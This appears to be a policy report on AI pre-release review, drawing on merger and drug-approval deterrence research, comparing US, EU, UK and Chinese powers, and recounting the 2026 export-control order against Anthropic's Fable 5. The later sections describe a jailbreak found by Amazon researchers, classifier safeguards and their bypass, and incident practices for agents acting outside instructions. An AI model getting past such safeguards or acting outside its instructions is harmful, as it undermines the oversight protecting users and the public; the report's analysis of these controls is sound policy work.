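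*Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2008; journal version 2009) tests whether blocking mergers deters companies from proposing them, with data from 28 competition authorities between 1992 and 2005. It uses each authority's recent blocks and settlements to predict how many mergers companies would notify the following year. Because mergers come in waves, it also controls for notifications in earlier years, the state of the stock market and changes in the law. A 10% rise in blocked mergers led to between 1.3% and 1.8% fewer notifications a year later. On the lower estimate, the United States received 4.7% fewer notifications in 2004 because its average number of blocks had risen from 11 to 15. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds because of how it handles years with no blocks.

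Settlements had no deterrent effect, and in some calculations notifications rose slightly after them. That makes sense if companies learn from a settlement that they can propose an aggressive deal and bargain afterwards. Settlements may still have persuaded companies to design milder mergers, but a count of notifications wouldn't show this, or whether the mergers that were never proposed would have been harmful. *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy*, by the same three economists (Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts), defends the number of proposals as a better measure than the mix.

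Other estimates disagree. A Dutch survey described by VoxEU suggested that each action by the national authority affected 7.5 potential mergers. A well-known 1992 study compared American mergers with those in Canada, which had hardly enforced its merger law before 1985, and found no sign that the Canadian deals were more harmful to competition. That may mean American law had little to deter. *Unintended consequences of MA* adds that the data behind several of these studies are more than 20 years old and that American industries have become more concentrated since.

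Removing a review is a simpler test of how firms respond to it than varying its strictness. From 1976, American companies had to notify the government before buying a firm worth more than about $10 million. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. The amendment did not change which mergers were legal, and the authorities could still challenge deals below the new threshold, but they had to find out about them on their own.

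Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared deals that became exempt from notification when the threshold rose to $50 million in 2001 with deals that companies still had to notify the authorities about. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. The duty to notify had therefore been deterring some mergers before 2001, without the authorities having to challenge them. Because he compared all the newly exempt deals, not only those just under $50 million, companies lowering a price to stay below the threshold would distort his results less.

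The law's supporters could reply, as *Stealth Mergers* (2024) sets out, that small mergers seldom matter and exempting them saves everyone time. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers between competitors need not mean higher prices or worse products. Research on American dialysis clinics partly answers him. Patients need treatment close to home, so a small deal can remove the only local rival. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis mergers almost entirely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought benefits of about $2 billion.

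### What a deadline does to a reviewer

Merger notification and drug approval both put a time limit on the reviewer. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected fees from drug companies and in return accepted targets for deciding on their applications, at first 12 months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with drugs approved at any other time.

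Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are rough, and the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been between 1.3 and 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result after correcting the errors. Carpenter and his co-authors revised the data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other political scientists examined more evidence and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

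Rushed review is a reasonable explanation for why drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline did worse than the comparison group. The main alternative explanation is that difficult applications take longer, so riskier drugs end up near the deadline. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken longer still. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the data are disputed.

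The nearest equivalent for AI is the 30-day window in Trump's June order. American testers don't approve or reject a model, so a rushed review would lead to a missed danger or a late report instead of a bad approval. If testers find a serious flaw on day 28, the developer has two days to fix it. The window also gives an unusually capable model the same time as a routine update, even though it needs more. Merger law deals with this by letting the authorities extend the wait when they ask the companies for more information. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would allow a second 30 days, which should help if testers have to give a reason for using it. If they don't, they may treat 60 days as the normal deadline and rush at the end as before. Testing could also continue after release, since the drug evidence concerns problems that emerged once patients were taking the medicine.

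### How far the findings apply to AI

Companies in several industries changed their conduct before regulators had made a decision, and AI developers probably do the same. But a merger elasticity from the 1990s or a sample of three credit-card announcements isn't enough to estimate how many weeks OpenAI would delay a model.

With only a few frontier developers, each has more reason to hold back alone, because one company's restraint reduces the whole industry's risk more when it is one of five than when it is one of 20. However, a rival also gains more from launching while the others wait. Developers could address this by agreeing on common limits, though jointly delaying products could attract antitrust suspicion. The Federal Trade Commission later investigated the drug makers' pledges as possible price-fixing. Having so few companies also leaves researchers with little data. Stango could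 compare 20 exposed lenders with a much larger group of others, whereas nearly every frontier developer is exposed to the same officials at the same time.

AI models also go out of date much faster than medicines. If a model has about six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day delay takes up a sixth of its life. For a drug with ten years left on its patent, the same delay takes up less than 1%. AI developers are therefore likely to resist delays more strongly than drug makers. Short product lives also limit the harm from a long block. If a model would have been obsolete after 26 weeks, a developer facing a 40-week ban loses only 26 weeks of sales, plus any customers and reputation it never recovers.

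Credit-card companies knew what would satisfy Congress because the threat included a specific number. There is no agreed equivalent for measuring the danger of an AI model, and the cyber test that decides whether the June order covers a model is classified. Developers may therefore concentrate on what outsiders can see, such as published test scores, safety frameworks and signed pledges. The drug makers did something similar when they coordinated list prices while the prices hospitals paid moved much less. To find out whether a threat has made a model safer, reviewers should test the version customers use, and test it again after political attention has faded.

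The merger findings depend most on a long record of enforcement, from which companies learned how strict an authority was. AI has no such record. The United States has issued one comparable order against a frontier model, and lifted it after 18 days. Other developers may regard that as closer to a settlement than to a block, and settlements did not discourage later mergers. A change of government can also make old decisions a poor guide. American regulators discouraged the merger of the telephone companies Sprint and T-Mobile in 2014 and allowed it four years later, which de Bodt, Cousin and colleagues cite as an example of unpredictable enforcement.

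Wollmann's result depends less on a track record, because companies only had to know that nobody would be checking. Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of computing power give developers just below that threshold the same assurance. Voluntary review gives it to every developer, since any of them can decline to submit a model. American merger control worked similarly before 1976, when companies had no duty to notify the government of a merger. Rivals merged quietly and combined their operations quickly, hoping that separating them would be impractical by the time the government noticed. A developer can make a release even harder to undo by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because no later order can recall downloaded copies.

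## Which governments can examine or stop a model before release

Several governments examine AI models before release and several can restrict them later, but the officials who examine models usually have no authority to block their release. To judge its risk of a block, a developer has to know which government body it is dealing with, what prompts that body to act and what that body can order.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

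President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 changed the direction of an administration that had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a pivot towards cybersecurity and towards evaluating models before deployment. In the background was Anthropic's decision two months earlier to keep Mythos off general sale. The order sets out a process with five steps:

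1. The agencies build a test. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop the classified cyber test and the threshold above which a model counts as covered.
2. A developer asks whether its model is covered, which it can do while the model is still in development. The NSA's director decides after consulting CISA and White House officials.
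3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The government has to protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
4. The two sides choose the first outside users together. The aim is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure find and repair their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
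5. The developer releases the model. The order provides for no verdict, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The White House text gives officials access for up to 30 days before a model goes to partners, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described access "for up to 30 days before release", which sounds like the public launch. If a company gave its partners a model on 1 March and released it to the public on 1 April, officials could have had it from 30 January, two months before the launch. The review therefore need not delay the launch if the company was already planning a partner stage, but a company that normally releases straight to the public would have to add at least one stage.

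The test covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that agencies are to assess how advanced models might serve both attack and defence. In *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, Steptoe expects the category to leave out routine business models and single-purpose systems.

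Section 3(c) rules out compulsory licensing but leaves the agencies' powers under other laws in place. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If testers kept a model for 45 days or leaked its details, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under trade-secret law or a separate contract.

The agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, among others, on the framework, and his department also issues export-control directives. A test result could therefore become grounds for a block. But the order calls for limits on how the government uses what it learns. If those limits kept test results from export-control officials, developers would have much less to fear from submitting a model. Outsiders can't tell whether the limits do this without seeing the framework.

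The agencies met their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and officials planned to show the criteria for covered models only to developers and researchers who needed them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report relaying Axios. The White House arranged to discuss the framework with industry on 4 August. CBS News found that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, the latest date for which its status is clear. The three companies that commented on the draft probably know what to expect, but smaller developers may not.

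Companies can refuse to take part, but they may lose customers if they do. Security executives interviewed for TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* expected participation to become an unofficial requirement, especially for companies that sell to government agencies or operators of critical infrastructure. One of them said that a federal review, even a voluntary one, could help a vendor win contracts. A company would then lose revenue by skipping the review even if doing so left its risk of a block unchanged. Large developers can handle a month's delay more easily than small ones, so customers' expectations would be harder for newcomers to meet. TechTarget also relays reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days.

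### The testing centre and the export-control office

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers are a separate route to review, and the centre's work extends beyond hacking. In October 2026, it and the private company Scale AI published a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models answered about half correctly, and the best managed about 67%. More worryingly, models usually still answered after recognising that a question could have a dangerous use. Scale is keeping the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

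The centre may struggle to carry out the reviews that companies do allow. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the Commerce Department fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had stopped publishing its regular assessments, and officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. It can still warn developers privately about flaws, but they may wonder who else will see the results when deciding whether to cooperate.

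On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for developers to start or resume a training run only if senior managers are satisfied with the risk. The agencies also want developers to report incidents and near-misses, and other laws may require them to report some incidents. All ten practices are voluntary, so the decision to stop a training run remains with the company's managers.

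The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is the American agency that has stopped a frontier model, although it does not review models. It acted after Fable 5 was on sale, but trade law did not require it to wait. Under the deemed-export rule, a letter from the bureau could restrict a model that has never left the company. The bureau would not have to test the model first, and it has no deadline for deciding whether to lift a restriction.

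This power cuts off American users only if the company can't separate them from foreigners, as Anthropic couldn't. American export rules also generally exempt technology that is already public. Forrest (2026) warns in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that orders made after release will not always work, particularly for open models. The bureau therefore has more reason to act early against a developer that plans to publish its weights than against one that sells access through its own servers.

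### What the American states require

California's SB 53 relies on companies to assess their own models and on the state to check their claims. Besides its safety framework, a large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of deployment, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and describing any part that outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

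The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. A company that expected a model to earn hundreds of millions of dollars a week would not delay its release to avoid one such fine, but it might do so to avoid publishing a weak safety report that customers, journalists and other officials would read.

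*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) defends this approach, in which the state first collects evidence about the risks, because rules written too early may entrench bad policy and rules written too late leave people exposed. It also acknowledges that California will need better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 does not let the state hold back a model based on what it learns. California's lawmakers gave up much of what was in the vetoed SB 1047 to get a law passed.

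New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul accepted that December follows California's disclosure model, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has adopted SB 315, which Ziosi also counts among the frameworks that California's law inspired. The three laws overlap so much that each new one probably adds little cost for a company that already complies with California's.

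The Trump administration is trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

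### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would change the federal position, and they differ most in whether an official could block a model's release. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would let states keep stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast.

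A draft bill from a group of senators would go further by placing a legal duty of care on AI companies, letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Developers would get a single set of rules, but a regulator could block their models. A company confident in its safety testing might accept this, because federal approval would also protect it from stricter state rules.

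The American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill to require NSA review, falls between the two. Developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through. If developers had to wait for approval instead, the same reviewer could delay a safe model indefinitely.

None of these proposals is likely to become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed will lapse then, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that most bills need 60 votes to overcome. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, they would need 31 more votes in the House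 and 11 in the Senate.

Trump's opposition to regulation is therefore the main obstacle to federal legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September and a president still opposed to regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks and describes proposals ranging from mandatory "kill switches" to a ban on superintelligence. It also describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

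Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the September accord as voluntary but open to future regulation, so it leaves the companies to police themselves for now. Developers still have some reason to respond to the bills, since a serious accident could quickly win the bills the votes they lack.

### The European Union's powers since August 2026

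The AI Act is the only law in force among the major Western powers that lets a regulator both demand access to a general-purpose model and order its provider to withdraw it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

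The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply, though Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each new model by the time they place it on the European market. If they act in good faith and supply an interim report by then, they may deliver the full version up to 15 business days after release.

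Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now use four main measures:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model, after consulting a board of the member states, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts and request access to the source code.
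- It can require a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine.

The Act sets no maximum length for an evaluation. Before asking for access or ordering a change, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider can also ask the EU's courts to suspend an order while they hear its appeal. These procedures give a company more warning and more chances to negotiate than Anthropic had in June.

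How far these powers reach before release is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the duty to notify can begin during training, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main training run, so the AI Office can learn that a powerful model is coming and ask about it. The Act does not impose a waiting period or require approval before launch. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are remedies for a model that is on the market or about to reach it, so an order to keep a model in the laboratory would probably face a legal challenge.

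The Commission does not appear to have ordered any provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the first four months, but that is too short a time to show whether it will. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, and the AI Office has never taken an evaluation through to a contested decision. Data-protection authorities in the member states have separate powers to stop a company processing personal data, and Italy's authority used them against ChatGPT in 2023, four months after its launch.

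### The United Kingdom's voluntary testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, like its American counterpart, depends on developers' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

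On 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a member told Parliament that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless, according to House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a dangerous launch.

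A successful bypass alone is weak grounds for a block, since the institute reported in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. A reviewer with the power to stop models would have to decide how difficult a bypass must be, and how much harm it may allow, for a model to be released. British law defines neither limit. The committee put the missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk first among ten gaps in the country's safeguards, ahead of the lack of a statutory right to examine models.

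To close the gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could make companies have their safety claims independently verified, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator might preserve some of the openness that developers now show to the institute, but only if the law limited what the institute could pass on.

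British law would have limited reach because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the country's jurisdiction. A regulator in London could stop a company from offering a model in Britain, but it could not pause training in California. A developer that disliked the terms might delay release only in Britain, as companies have done with other markets. British users would lose the model, while foreign criminals could still use it against British targets. The power to pause training would matter mainly for companies that train models in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

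The government has not accepted the proposal. In July 2025 it said, in reply to a parliamentary question, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026 a House of Commons committee asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. Prime Minister Andy Burnham partly answered on 30 November, when he called for human control of AI systems, transparency about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. As IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* describes them, none of these four safeguards would let a regulator hold back a model, and he offered companies the AI Security Institute's help without requiring them to accept it. Governments normally reply to committee reports within about two months, so a formal answer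 should come in January 2027.

### China's filing system

China already requires official clearance before some AI services can launch. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should ask the model at least 1,000 questions and check that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so this review is much better at catching a chatbot that criticises the government than one that can break into computer networks.

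The filing duty applies to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights for use abroad may therefore avoid the check that applies to its own chatbot at home. But regulators have considerable informal influence over Chinese companies, and a developer that ignored a private warning would be taking a serious risk regardless of the filing rules.

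### The powers compared

| Regime | Who acts | What triggers it | What the developer provides | Time allowed | Power to stop a model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Developer volunteers a model that passes the classified cyber threshold | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None |
| US, testing agreements | CAISI (now CAISSI) | Agreement with the developer | Access, often with safeguards reduced | No fixed legal limit | None |
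| US, export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security | Officials' view of national security | Nothing in advance | None; can take effect at once | Yes, for access by foreigners |
| California, New York (from 2027) | Attorney general and state offices | Computing power and revenue | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | Model report due by launch | None |
| European Union | Commission's AI Office | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, documents and, on request, access | Notification within two weeks; no waiting period | Doubtful; clear once the model is on the market |
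| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | Access to the model | No fixed legal limit | None; a committee has proposed one |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Public service that could shape opinion | Security assessment and filing | Before launch | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

Two of these governments, China and the United States, have a clear power to block a model before release. China's power depends on a review that concentrates on content and that a company can prepare for. The United States can act without a review, so a developer may receive a letter from the export-control office whether it gives the NSA and CAISI everything they ask for or nothing. The US government therefore poses the more immediate threat to an American company, which cannot reliably reduce the risk by cooperating. The European Commission has published its procedures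 and can impose far larger penalties than the states can, but a company can release its model first and dispute the Commission's objections afterwards.

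## Models held back by government order or request in 2026

American officials restricted models from two companies between April and July 2026. They opposed Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to more organisations, ordered the company to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers. Only the order had legal force, but the companies also complied with the requests.

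### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, which already gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. This would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan over security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and described Anthropic's talks with the government about adding organisations as collaborative.

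No law obviously gave the White House a say in who could use a private company's model, but Anthropic accepted the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thought it would have been unwise to defy the White House. Officials do not seem to have named a penalty, but the Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic in February for not letting the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation no American company had received before. The two sides had only just started to mend relations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

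This is still fairly weak evidence that threats work. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general sale, and postponing 70 additions harmed it much less than withdrawing a product would have. The organisations waiting for access probably lost more than Anthropic did. According to thezvi, the European Union was pressing Anthropic to let key EU firms use the model, and Anthropic wanted to agree.

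Within weeks of the refusal, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The longer list damaged officials' trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. An informal approval has no written terms, so the two sides may have understood it differently.

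### How an export-control letter works

Under most American export controls on technology, a company uses a published list to find its product's classification number and check whether it needs a licence to sell to a given country. With an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead tells one company confidentially that a particular export now requires a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, and that the letter to Anthropic had not. The bureau can relax or withdraw the requirement by sending another letter.

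Lutnick's letter of 12 June warned Anthropic of civil and criminal penalties if it gave foreigners access to either model without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

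Neither ground fits easily. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't specify which military uses the models would serve. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, because the user receives answers but never holds the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill now before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power.

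The government's best argument may rest on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation works well enough, giving someone access to a model also gives away part of its technology. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument is legally sufficient, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though laboriously, and the rules on showing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exempt finished programs. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

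These doubts did little to help Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, because it would have risked prosecution as soon as it ignored the letter, and a court would have needed time to rule.

Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Checking its direct customers would not have been enough, because businesses build Anthropic's models into their own software, such as sales tools and coding programs, which may have users in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out whether foreign employees could reach the models through such tools.

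A developer that verified nationality in advance could keep serving its American customers after a similar letter, but it would have to collect identity documents from people who now sign up with an email address.

### The 90-minute deadline

The letter followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy first raised it with the White House on a call about something else. But in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*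 (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet | Officials |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Amodei | Person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Anthropic source |
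| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

The 90-minute figure seems to come mainly from Anthropic's side. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, attributes it to two people familiar with the discussions, without saying which side they were on. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official instead called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, only the deadline.

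Both versions may be partly true. If the demand came at 1 p.m., the deadline passed at 2:30 and the letter arrived almost three hours after that, which leaves time for the three calls with Amodei that officials describe. An official's claim in Axios that talks went on for hours early on Friday is harder to reconcile with a first request around noon. By Anthropic's timings, the company had a little over five hours between that request and a binding order, not just 90 minutes. That was still very little notice for a model that the US and British governments had helped to test for weeks before its launch.

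David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could hardly have fixed the problem that afternoon, since it spent part of the next 18 days training a fix. Its realistic choice was to take the models down voluntarily or under an order. A threat gives a company little reason to comply when complying would hurt it almost as much as the penalty. Amodei also believed that officials had misunderstood the jailbreak, so he had some hope of changing their minds. By refusing, however, he gave up control over when the models could return.

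### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and says it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The earlier statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

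Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. As a safety margin, it sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique unlocked something within that margin and did not come close to unlocking dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

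Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Kessler testified that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

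An administration official told Axios that the eight other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. If the concern is the ability behind the safeguards, even a small hole in them matters more in Fable 5 than in a weaker model. This is the best argument for the order, but it supports an urgent request for a repair more clearly than it supports a worldwide licence requirement.

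Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison with other models. The government has given the public much less to check. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's description of the centre as where the department assesses models, unless the tests came after the order.

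Officials' distrust over the Mythos list may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that on 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model with abilities close to Mythos's, and met much less political resistance. This may be because OpenAI was offering the model to security companies and researchers, while Fable 5 was open to everyone. The Pentagon dispute may also explain the difference, though Sacks rejected any connection.

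### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model has them, and Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5. By 18 June the two sides were discussing how to judge which jailbreaks were serious, which gave Anthropic a demand it could meet.

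On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

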